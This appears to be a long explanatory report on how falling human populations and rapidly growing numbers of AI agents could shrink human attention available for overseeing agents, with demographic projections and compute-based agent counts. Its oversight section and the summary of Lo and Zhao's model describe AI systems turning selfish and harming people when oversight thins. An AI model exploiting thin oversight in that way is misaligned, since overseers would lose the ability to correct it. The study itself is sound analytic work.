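# Falling human populations and the ratio of human overseers to AI agents

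## What is the ratio of human overseers to AI agents, and why might it matter?

An AI agent is software that uses a trained AI model to take a series of actions, such as writing code or sending messages, towards a goal. Companies run many agents at once. An overseer is a person assigned to watch agents and to correct or stop them when they go wrong. The ratio of human overseers to AI agents is the number of people doing this work divided by the number of agents running.

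The ratio of human overseers to AI agents is a concern because the supply of agents can grow much faster than the supply of people. A trained model can be copied in minutes if a chip is available to run the copy, while a person takes about two decades to raise and train. Birth rates are also falling across most of the world, so the supply of people may shrink while the supply of agents grows. If people have to oversee the agents, human attention could become scarce relative to the agents' activity.

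*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the MIT researchers Lo and Zhao (2026), takes a human generation as 25 to 30 years and one cycle of training and deploying a model as three months to a year. Between 25 and 120 AI cycles therefore fit into one human generation. This ratio understates how much faster AI populations can grow, because a company can add copies in the middle of a cycle whenever it has the hardware.

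### Agents, copies and oversight

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop. A large language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next one. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent under this definition.

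Counting agents is harder than defining them. A copy, or instance, is one of many simultaneous runs of the same trained model. A thousand copies share the same weights (the numbers that training produced), but each can have its own task and history. Agents can also start subagents to do parts of a job, and it is not obvious whether to count these as one agent or several. Lo and Zhao avoid this problem by measuring computing power. Their unit is the amount needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. For oversight, it is more natural to count concurrent agents, meaning those running at the same moment. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI reported roughly 10,000 concurrent agents on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.

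Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on law and governance, uses a similar standard, that people should be able to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. How much human time oversight takes depends on its form.

Approving each action takes the most human attention, since the agent must wait for a person to say yes to every step it proposes. Under monitoring, the agent carries on by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A third arrangement is to set rules beforehand and audit the records afterwards. This takes very little attention per action but finds mistakes only after the agent has made them, which may be too late if an action is irreversible. Approving everything, however, removes much of the reason for having an agent, and *Regulating AI Agents* lists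 this drawback among the obstacles to effective oversight.

As users gain experience with AI agents, they seem to shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarizes a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including through its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. The top users let it work for more than forty minutes at a time. Users who approve fewer actions therefore aren't necessarily paying less attention, though it is unclear whether their interruptions catch as many problems as the approvals did.

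### Three ratios and a formula

Writers on this subject use "the ratio of humans to AI" to mean at least three different quantities, which are easy to confuse.

The broadest version of the ratio is the number of AI agents per living person. In *Agentworld*, a research brief on mixed societies of humans and AI, Bratton asks readers to consider 8 billion human minds alongside 800 billion or a trillion human-level AI minds. That is 100 or 125 AI minds per person.

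The number of agents per overseer, or oversight ratio, is much higher than the number of agents per person, because most people oversee nothing. If one person in a thousand in Bratton's imagined world were an overseer, each would have at least 100,000 agents to oversee. How the ratio changes as the population shrinks depends on the share of people who oversee agents, and employers can change that share far faster than birth rates can change the population.

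Another measure is the number of agent decisions per hour of human review. It depends on how busy the agents are and on the escalation rate, which is the share of their decisions that they pass to a person. An organisation can lower the escalation rate without hiring anyone or switching off any agents.

A useful way to connect people's time with agents' time is attention per agent-hour, the human minutes of oversight available for each hour that an agent runs:

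$$\text{attention per agent-hour}=\frac{\text{overseers}\times\text{minutes each works}}{\text{agents}\times\text{hours each runs}}$$

A hypothetical firm with 10 reviewers and 1,000 agents illustrates the arithmetic. Each reviewer works 40 hours a week, so together they supply 24,000 minutes of attention. The agents run day and night, for a total of 168,000 agent-hours a week. That works out to just under 9 seconds of human attention for each hour that an agent works.

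If the agents ran only 40 hours a week, the same reviewers could spend 36 seconds on each agent-hour. The oversight ratio would still be 100 agents per reviewer, which is a good reason not to rely on that ratio alone. The ratio also makes the round-the-clock firm look better staffed than it is. If ten people each work 40 hours, with their shifts spread evenly over the week, an average of 2.4 reviewers are on duty at any moment, or one for about every 420 running agents.

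If each agent makes 30 decisions an hour, the agents together make about 5 million a week. With 400 hours of review, that is 12,600 decisions per review hour, or 3.5 a second, which is too fast for anyone to judge. If only 1% are escalated, the load falls to 126 an hour and a reviewer has nearly half a minute for each, which could conceivably be enough for small matters. Much then depends on whether that 1% includes the decisions that needed a person. Reid and colleagues say that one failure to expect as agents multiply is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

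The formula's main weakness is that it treats every minute of oversight as equally good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems erodes the cognitive abilities that reliable oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier work about automation, not a new experiment. If they are right, a firm could keep its seconds per agent-hour steady for years and still end up with worse oversight.

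### The argument in premises

Put together, the fall in births and the spread of agents suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The number of people will fall.
2. The number of AI agents will rise.
3. Oversight needs human time in proportion to what the agents do.
4. Democratic control depends on such oversight. (Democratic control is citizens' ability to choose, direct and remove those who govern, including those who govern by means of AI.)

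The conclusion is that human attention per unit of agent activity will fall, and that democratic control will weaken as a result.

Later sections test each premise. On premise 1, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) argues in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* that births are already too few to sustain human numbers. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2025), in *The Debate over Falling Fertility*, expect the global population to decline later this century. Premise 2 is the least controversial of the four, although chips and electricity limit how far and how fast the number of AI agents can grow.

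Premise 3 looks like the weakest part of the argument. It would be true if people had to approve every action, since twice as many actions would then need twice as many approvals, but not if people could learn most of what there is to know about all copies of a model by checking one. Premise 4 concerns governments more than firms. A ministry that gives its casework to agents can answer to voters only if someone can find out what the agents did and change it, but it is far from clear how many people that takes.

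The argument is also incomplete, because a smaller population means fewer overseers only if the share of people who oversee AI agents stays about the same or falls. A country could lose a third of its population and still double its overseers by tripling that share. Even a drop in the human attention available for oversight does harm only if there was none to spare. A firm whose reviewers spend half the day on trivial approvals could lose some reviewers and be no worse off.

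### Who has linked the two trends

A few writers have discussed population decline and the growth of AI together, mostly in relation to economic growth. *The Handoff to Bots* (2025), an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his blog, The Technium, is the most direct. It has no exact date, but Schaefer's reply, *From Work to What?*, posted on 3 March 2025, described it as a week old.

Kelly notes that official forecasts put the start of global population decline about four decades away, but he suspects it will start in two, perhaps less. He argues that past gains in living standards came with growing populations, so a shrinking humanity needs another source of growth. His answer is a handoff "from those who are born to those who are made", in which AI agents become both the workers and the consumers. Most messages would pass between machines, and agents would do most of their thinking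 for other agents. People would remain the main beneficiaries and spend their time on art, exploration and one another's company.

In Kelly's scenario, nobody has the job of checking the agents. The closest he comes is asking that they have sufficient "moral training" before they take over, so most of the human effort comes at the beginning. He also thinks that people should not do any job where productivity matters. If that rule applied to oversight, machines would do the checking too.

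Cowen (2026), in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, observes that the ratio of AIs to humans is rising rapidly, and imagines countries with a fraction of their present populations alongside billions of agents. He first concludes that the relative financial returns to being human will rise, notably in work that calls for charisma, persuasion or awkward physical tasks. He is writing about the labour market in general, but if the same held for overseers, better pay would attract more people to the work and partly correct the shortage. Pethokoukis (2026), an economics commentator, remarks on the "amazing coincidence" that smart machines are rising just as humanity goes into decline.

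*Agentworld* comes closer to addressing oversight. Benjamin Bratton wrote it for Antikythera, a research body in the philosophy of technology, which opened a call for papers on the theme on 25 June 2026. In a passage headed "The Old Hard Cap vs. Virtual Demographics", Bratton contrasts falling births in technologically complex societies, from Seoul to Oslo, with a population explosion in agents, and concludes that the ratio of human to non-human minds "begins to tilt". He suggests that the human role is moving towards "value-setting, oversight, and long-horizon judgment", but then wonders whether it might be something else. In that passage he does not estimate how many people the oversight would take. Antikythera describes the project as neither forecasting nor speculative fiction in the usual sense, so the figure of a trillion minds is not a prediction.

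Lo and Zhao treat the question formally in a draft of 18 November 2026, which models a human and an AI population that affect each other's growth. In their model, AI systems that share weights or infrastructure sometimes fail together, and people help to restore them. If people favour the systems that have served them well, competition among AI systems can reward helpful behaviour. In one version, people have a fixed total capacity for restoration, $\mathcal{H}$, shared among $N_A$ copies, so each gets $\mathcal{H}/N_A$. As the number of copies grows, each one's share shrinks, and so does its benefit from helping people. Where the AI population can keep growing without human help, helpful behaviour eventually disappears, even if the technology never improves.

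Another version makes the opposite assumption, that a repair to shared weights serves every copy at once, so adding copies does not dilute human capacity. That capacity now depends on the number of people, so a smaller population has less of it. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of failures from the same starting point, in a case where AI systems could also recover by themselves. In 52% of the runs, AI behaviour became helpful enough, soon enough, to keep human numbers growing. The parameters were picked for illustration, so the nearly even split is not a forecast, but it shows that luck in the early failures can decide the outcome.

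The two versions correspond to the dispute over premise 3. More agents means less oversight for each if oversight is like a fixed stock of help that copies must share, but the number of copies hardly matters if oversight is like a software patch. We cannot tell from the model which comparison is right, because people in it ration help with recovery, and their accuracy in telling helpful systems from selfish ones stays the same however many copies there are. Lo and Zhao also assume that human numbers would grow if AI did not exist, so any decline in their model comes from the harm that AI does, not from falling birth rates.

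## How many people will there be?

The argument's first premise, that the number of people will fall, is almost certainly wrong for the next 25 years and probably right by the end of the century. The main forecasters all expect the world's population to grow from a little over 8 billion today to a peak between 9 and just over 10 billion. Their dates for the peak differ by about three decades, and they disagree much more about what happens afterward.

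### How demographers make a projection

Nearly all demographers project populations with the cohort-component method. They start with the number of people of each age and sex and move forward in steps, usually of one or five years. At each step they subtract expected deaths, add or subtract migrants, and add the babies that women of each age are likely to have. Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 30, of whom one in a thousand dies during the year and one in ten has a baby. A year later it has 99,900 women aged 31 and about 10,000 more infants. Doing the same calculation for every other age gives the whole population, which is the starting point for the next year.

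Population projections all use the same arithmetic, so they differ only in their starting counts and rates. Migration nearly cancels out for the world as a whole. Leaving it out of the UN's projection changes the total for 2100 by only 12 million people, or about 0.12%, according to *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024). Death rates matter more, but most of the uncertainty is in the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates.

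The replacement level is the fertility rate at which a population eventually stops growing or shrinking, leaving migration aside. In rich countries it is about 2.1 rather than 2, because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few girls die before they can have children. The worldwide figure is higher. According to The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here*, women need to have 2.08 children on average to have one girl, and only 94% of girls live to childbearing age, so global replacement is 2.08 ÷ 0.94, or 2.21.

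A population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below this level, which demographers call momentum. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explains to Thompson that a couple with one child has not replaced itself, but the birth still adds a person while the couple and their own parents are alive. The population falls only once the large older generations die. Past growth also leaves many potential mothers, so births can stay high even if each woman has fewer children. In Japan, fertility fell below replacement in 1974, but deaths did not overtake births until 2005.

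### The UN's projection and its rivals

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Population momentum accounts for 79% of the growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. It usually revises its projections every two years, but in late October 2026 it still listed the 2024 edition as its latest.

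The UN has lowered its population projections in recent editions. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100 with no peak by then, the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition moved the peak to 2084. The UN lowered its figures for Asia, Africa and Latin America but raised them for Europe and North America.

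The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, expects an earlier and lower peak. Its 2020 paper in The Lancet, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, put the peak at 9.7 billion in 2064, with a fall to 8.8 billion by 2100. MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy* attributes the difference largely to faster falls in fertility, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. IHME tied fertility to how much schooling women have and how many of those who want contraception can get it. If every country met the UN's development targets for both by 2030, IHME projected that the population in 2100 would be only 6.3 billion.

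A 2024 IHME study projected an even lower world fertility rate of 1.59 in 2100, compared with the UN's 1.8. BioEdge's *What does the world's 'low-fertility' future look like?* (2026) reports that the study also projects fertility below replacement level in more than 97% of countries and territories by then.

The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna also builds education into its projections, yet its results are close to the UN's. The demographer Samir KC has extended this work to 2300, as described in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna and one of the centre's partners. In KC's central scenario, the population peaks around 2080, falls 2.4% by 2100, and then falls another 58% to about 4.2 billion in 2300. These figures imply a population of roughly 10 billion in 2100.

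| Forecast | Peak year | Peak population | Population in 2100 | Fertility assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Population Division | 2084 | 10.3 billion | 10.2 billion | 1.8 in 2100 |
| IHME (2020) | 2064 | 9.7 billion | 8.8 billion | 1.66 in 2100 |
| IIASA, central scenario | about 2080 | about 10.2 billion | about 10 billion | 1.75 in the long run |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 2056 | about 9 billion | not given | close to the UN's low scenario |

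The gaps come mainly from differences in the fertility column. *Dimensions of global population projections* likewise concludes that long-run forecasts of whether population peaks, and how steeply it then falls, depend primarily on fertility assumptions. The gap between KC's lowest and highest scenarios grows from 1.6-fold in 2100 to 16-fold in 2300, when they range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

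### Is the world already below replacement?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) give the lowest forecast in the table in *Terra Incognita*. They think global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate, for the first time in human history. Aris (2026) sets out the evidence in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. In recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950, separating a common worldwide trend from trends particular to each country. The common trend peaked in 1978. Of the national trends, 219 point downwards and none has levelled off.

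The 37 countries had 1.65 million fewer births than the UN expected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The UN had therefore expected about 17.7 million births there, roughly an eighth of the world's yearly total of some 135 million. If the UN were right everywhere else, world births would be only 1.2% below its estimate, but that would still lower the current fertility rate from 2.24, the figure Bloom and colleagues use, to about 2.21, which is the replacement level. If the whole world had the same 9.3% shortfall, the rate would be near 2.03. So the world seems to be at replacement or slightly below it. The exact year it crossed that level is less certain because birth records are poor in much of sub-Saharan Africa. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that it was most likely 2023, but that better data might move it by a year either way.

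Future fertility rates matter far more than today's. Fernández-Villaverde also told Thompson that his path coincides with the UN's low-fertility scenario, and described the dispute as one over "the second decimal". That is a fair description of the dispute over today's rate, but not over the coming decades. Nater (2024) explains in *UN population scenarios* that every other woman in the low scenario has one fewer child than in the main projection, a difference of half a child per woman.

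The UN's demographers have statistical reasons for their higher path. They estimate each country's future fertility from its own history and from the pattern in all other countries, which helps when a country has had low fertility for only a short time. Their model assumes that once a country's long decline is over, the rate will fluctuate around a long-term level instead of falling further. Fertility has recovered before in Russia and the Czech Republic, where it fell below 1.2 children per woman around 1999 and later climbed above 1.7, although it has since dropped again in both.

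Part of such a recovery is due to timing. When women put off having children, the yearly fertility rate drops even if they end up with just as many, and it rises again when the delay stops lengthening. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also accept this, but they expect only "a small rebound" from it. They guess that long-run fertility will be about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in Northern Europe, though they allow that AI or a change in the population's makeup could make these guesses wrong.

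The choice of comparison countries is also debatable. *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico* (2023) proposes using only countries that already have low fertility, because experts in an earlier survey thought worldwide convergence around 2.1 children per woman was unlikely. A forecaster who uses only these countries will expect less of a recovery.

Fernández-Villaverde also attributes the UN's numbers to the difficulty an institution has in changing its message after warning about overpopulation for so long. He may be right, but the UN's motives don't affect whether the statistical case for a levelling-off is sound. The UN's past errors are better evidence against its projections. Thompson reports that its demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but the real number was 230,000. Others also underestimated the speed of the decline. Fernández-Villaverde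 says that in 2001 he would have guessed a fertility rate of 1.7 or 1.8 for Colombia in 2026, and it is about 1.1.

The world's population will probably peak before 2084, the year the UN projects. The UN's recent revisions have all been downwards, and births counted since the latest one have mostly been below its projections. Whether the peak comes as early as the 2050s depends heavily on Africa. According to Our World in Data, women there still have almost four children each, and the UN expects that number to approach two only by the end of the century.

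### People of working age

Overseers come from the adult population, so the number of working-age people matters more than the total. The UN's projections imply that this number will keep rising for about half a century. Of today's 8.2 billion people, roughly 2.4 billion are under 18 and 0.85 billion are 65 or older, so about 5 billion are aged 18 to 64. The UN Population Division expects the number of people aged 65 or older to reach 2.2 billion in the late 2070s and overtake the number under 18. Subtracting about 2.2 billion for each group from a projected total of nearly 10.3 billion leaves about 5.9 billion people aged 18 to 64, almost a fifth more than now.

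Projections of the adult population through 2046 depend little on the dispute over fertility, because everyone who will be 20 or older in that year is already alive. After that, the projections diverge. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that annual births peaked around 2012, so the number of people turning 20 each year should peak in the early 2030s. The working-age population can still grow for a while afterwards, as long as more people enter it than leave it.

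The growth will be very uneven. The UN expects the number of people aged 20 to 64 to keep rising through 2054 in about 100 of 237 countries and areas. Many of the others are already shrinking. The total population has passed its peak in 63 countries and areas, which held 28% of the world's people in 2024.

### China, Japan and South Korea

The steepest declines are in East Asia. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. China recorded 9.54 million births in 2024, Japan about 686,000 and South Korea about 238,000. Aris adds that Japan has since reported its tenth straight yearly fall in births, while South Korea's fertility rate has risen for two years but is still only around 0.8.

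Multiplying a country's yearly births by its life expectancy gives the population it would settle at if births stayed constant. For China that is about 9.54 million × 79, or 750 million people. Japan would settle at about 58 million, against 124 million now, and South Korea at 20 million, against 52 million. These figures are too high unless fertility rises, because births will keep falling as smaller generations reach childbearing age. There is little sign of such a rise in China. Thompson cites a study of Chinese survey data in which the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023.

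Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Pielke (2025), in *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, cites Fernández-Villaverde's figures of 1.44 births per woman for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey, both below the US rate.

### How fast a population halves

Once momentum has run out, a steady fertility rate below replacement shrinks every generation by the same proportion. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is 1.5 ÷ 2.1, or about 71%, of the size of the last. The time it takes for numbers to halve is

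$$T_{1/2}=G\times\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(2.1/f)}$$

where $f$ is the fertility rate and $G$ is the length of a generation, here 30 years.

| Fertility rate | Each generation as a share of the last | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 135 |
| 1.66 | 79% | 88 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 62 |
| 1.2 | 57% | 37 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 22 |

Small differences in fertility near replacement have a large effect on how fast a population shrinks. A drop from 1.8 to 1.5 children per woman cuts the population's halving time by more than half.

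The formula leaves out the age structure, but it agrees fairly well with full projections. Spears and colleagues ran the cohort-component method for centuries beyond 2100. In their scenario where fertility worldwide converges to 1.2, East Asia's rate when they wrote, the population reaches 1 billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380, a halving time of 40 years. At 1.5, it reaches 1 billion around 2400 and takes another 70 years to halve. Their halving times are slightly longer than the formula's, as expected when few people die young and replacement fertility is therefore closer to 2.

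The population falls faster in an older set of scenarios. Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov found in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* that fertility of about 1.5 children per woman would leave 2.3 to 2.9 billion people by 2200.

The population's age structure would change as well as its size. If the world settled at 1.2 children per woman, Spears and colleagues calculate that there would be 150 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. Once children are counted too, less than 40% of the population would be of working age. The calculation assumes that life expectancy eventually reaches 100, which makes the ratio higher than it would be with today's lifespans, and people who live that long may work past 65.

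### Would the decline stop by itself?

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, two of the researchers behind those long projections, see no good reason for the common assumption that a shrinking population would eventually level off. The decline would stop only if fertility rose back to about two children per woman, not if it merely stopped falling. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) therefore looked for countries where fertility had made such a return. They used completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, because the timing of births doesn't affect it.

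Completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries in the Human Fertility Database and has not returned to 2.1 in any of them, according to a count quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a post on an economics blog. Government policy has not changed this. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, which briefly raised the yearly fertility rate but did not change completed fertility. Spending has done little better in Singapore, which has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026. Aris reports that the country's fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025.

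This is good evidence that low fertility lasts for a generation, but weaker evidence that it lasts for centuries. Completed fertility is known only for women now in their late forties or older, so most of the 24 countries have had little time to recover. They also went through many of the same social changes together, so they amount to fewer than 24 independent tests.

One reason to expect an eventual recovery is that some groups, often very religious ones, have many children, who tend to have many children in turn. If 1% of a population averaged 4.2 children per woman, enough to double every generation, and everyone else averaged 1.5, the total would fall for four generations, to about 42% of its starting size. It would then grow, because the high-fertility group would be adding more people than the rest of the population was losing.

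To go on growing, the group has to keep both its high birth rate and its children. If half the children leave and adopt the habits of the majority, the group stops growing. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, point out that fertility can keep falling in every group at once, even if children of large families go on having more children than average. Fertility declined across generations in all but two of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined. Their argument means that a recovery of this kind is not inevitable. It is still possible, because over several centuries it would take only one small group that kept both its birth rate and its children for long enough.

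Longer lives alone would raise the population once but wouldn't slow its decline for long. If people live ten years longer, the population at any moment includes ten more years' worth of births. But the next generation is no larger unless people also have more children, so the yearly rate of decline soon returns to what it was. Spears and colleagues already assume a life expectancy of 100, compared with 73 today, and raising it to 120 hardly changes their results.

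If fertility returns to replacement, the population will stay at whatever size it has reached, so its long-term size will depend on when the recovery starts. Spears and colleagues estimate that a recovery starting in 2125 would leave about 8 billion people, while one starting in 2175 would leave between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen in the meantime.

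## How many AI agents can be run?

The chips made by the end of 2027 could probably run tens of millions of AI agents at once, or nearly two billion if the agents use a model that needs little compute. These figures assume all the chips run agents. The number of agents at work will be much smaller if companies use most of their chips for something else or can't find enough work for the agents.

### The general method

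Estimates of how many agents can run divide the available computing capacity by the capacity that one agent needs:

$$\text{concurrent agents}=\frac{\text{computing capacity}\times\text{share used for agents}}{\text{capacity one agent needs}}$$

A company with 10,000 chips that can each run five agents could run 50,000 agents. If it needed half the chips to train new models, it could run only 25,000.

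The capacity one agent needs depends heavily on memory. A language model writes text one token at a time, with each token averaging about three-quarters of a word. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights and a stored record of the session so far, called the KV cache. All the agents on a chip can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives the example of a chip that a leading AI company might have in 2027. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. A very large model's weights take up 5, and Dean reserves 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the agents' caches. An agent whose session has reached 20,000 tokens needs about 25 gigabytes of cache, so the chip can hold 440 such agents. To write one more token for each of them, the chip has to read 16 terabytes of weights and caches.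 It can do this 45 times a second, so each agent writes 45 tokens a second.

The number of agents depends heavily on the length of their sessions. If each agent had accumulated 200,000 tokens, it would need ten times as much memory, and the chip could hold only 44 agents. A smaller model would allow more agents, because it leaves more room for caches and its weights take less time to read.

Testers can also measure the number of agents per chip directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, replays recorded coding-agent sessions on real hardware to find how many agents the hardware can sustain without becoming too slow. In the first results, each GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, sustained 57.5 agents, while each older H200 sustained 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

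### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, published an estimate for the whole world in October 2026. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain that it starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because the supply of this memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The calculation has three steps:

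1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many chips equivalent to a GB300 they could build with it.
3. Multiply the number of chips by the number of agents that each can run at the same moment.

An agent in this calculation is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models, the most capable ones available. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model.

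Li and Bye also convert agents into full-time workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops equals 168 ÷ 40, or 4.2, full-time workers. This brings the frontier estimate to roughly 140 to 700 million workers and the DeepSeek estimate to 8 billion. The conversion counts only hours and does not adjust for speed or quality, although Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

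The benchmark can be used to estimate roughly how many chips these numbers imply. If one GB300 runs 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, then 1.9 billion agents need about 33 million chips. With frontier models, each of those chips would run between one and five agents, so the more efficient DeepSeek model allows 11 to 58 times as many agents on the same hardware.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion agents the upper bound. This is the highest of Epoch AI's figures, but it is not a physical limit, because an even smaller model would allow more agents. It is unclear whether anyone would want billions of less capable agents.

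A more realistic count would allow for the other uses of AI chips. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. That 20% could run 7 to 34 million frontier agents, or 380 million agents on DeepSeek. Dean forecasts that in 2027 the leading AI company will use 19% to 26% of its computing power to serve customers and run its own AI researchers, and the rest for training, experiments, generating data and monitoring.

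### Counting tokens instead of sessions

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch compared the number of tokens that OpenAI's models generate in a day with the number that would match one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways:

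- **From hardware.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 and 2024, for running models. They could perform about $10^{25}$ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
- **From usage.** ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, and software developers' use added another quarter, the total was 20 trillion.

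Combining the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of tokens that equals a person's work is less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would match the thinking of 80 million people. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a set of software tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a full working day would take 0.8 to 8 million. By this measure, OpenAI could deploy only 2.4 to 24 million AI workers. Epoch AI combined this range with the 80 million to reach its median of 7 million.

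Some earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. OpenAI's $10^{25}$ operations a day are about $1.2\times10^{20}$ a second. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ a second, this is enough for only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's post describes this result as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the difference is about 70 times by the post's figures.

The brain method gives such a low number because it allots each digital worker a whole brain's worth of computing, and language models use far less per word. Thinking at 380 words a minute takes about 8.4 tokens a second. GPT-5 could generate those with roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, at least 200 times fewer than the brain supposedly performs. The brain method also ignores that hardware running all day can cover three eight-hour shifts. These figures don't show that GPT-5 can think as well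 as a person with less computing. METR's tasks show that it often needs more tokens, and there are jobs it could not do with any number of them. The brain figure is also very uncertain, so it is a poor basis for counting agents now that we can measure how much computing models use.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

In 2024, forecasters often estimated a company's computing capacity from its training runs, since the chips that trained a model can also run copies of it. GPT-4's training took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations over roughly three months, so OpenAI must have had chips that could perform at least $2.4\times10^{18}$ operations a second. This is a sensible minimum, but OpenAI's total capacity soon far exceeded it. By Epoch AI's figures, the hardware that OpenAI used to run models in late 2025 could perform as many operations in two days as GPT-4's training took in total.

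Dean's April 2025 forecast has been more accurate so far. Dean predicted that the world's AI chips would amount to 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* later put the cumulative total at more than 15 million, reasonably close to the 2025 figure. Dean also expected the leading AI company to spend $40 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent at almost exactly that annual rate in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

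The forecast is also consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for 2027. Dean expected manufacturers to produce 96 million H100-equivalents from 2025 through 2027. If each of the 33 million GB300s inferred above equals 2.5 H100s, which is Dean's figure for the chip's close predecessor, they would total about 82 million H100-equivalents.

Dean's number of AI copies is much smaller than Epoch AI's because it covers only the AI researchers inside one company. Their number rises from 300,000 in early 2027 to 600,000 at the end of the year (the forecast's summary says about 1 million), and they use only 6% of the company's computing power. Running the same number of copies per H100-equivalent on all 100 million in the world would give about 60 million copies, well within Epoch AI's range of 33 to 171 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Dean's copies are far more capable than today's models,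 run several times faster and use specialised chips that didn't exist at the time.

### How fast capacity is growing

The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That average includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is still slowing, but the trend isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

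The capacity to run agents has grown faster than computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip serves agents. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power became nearly 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

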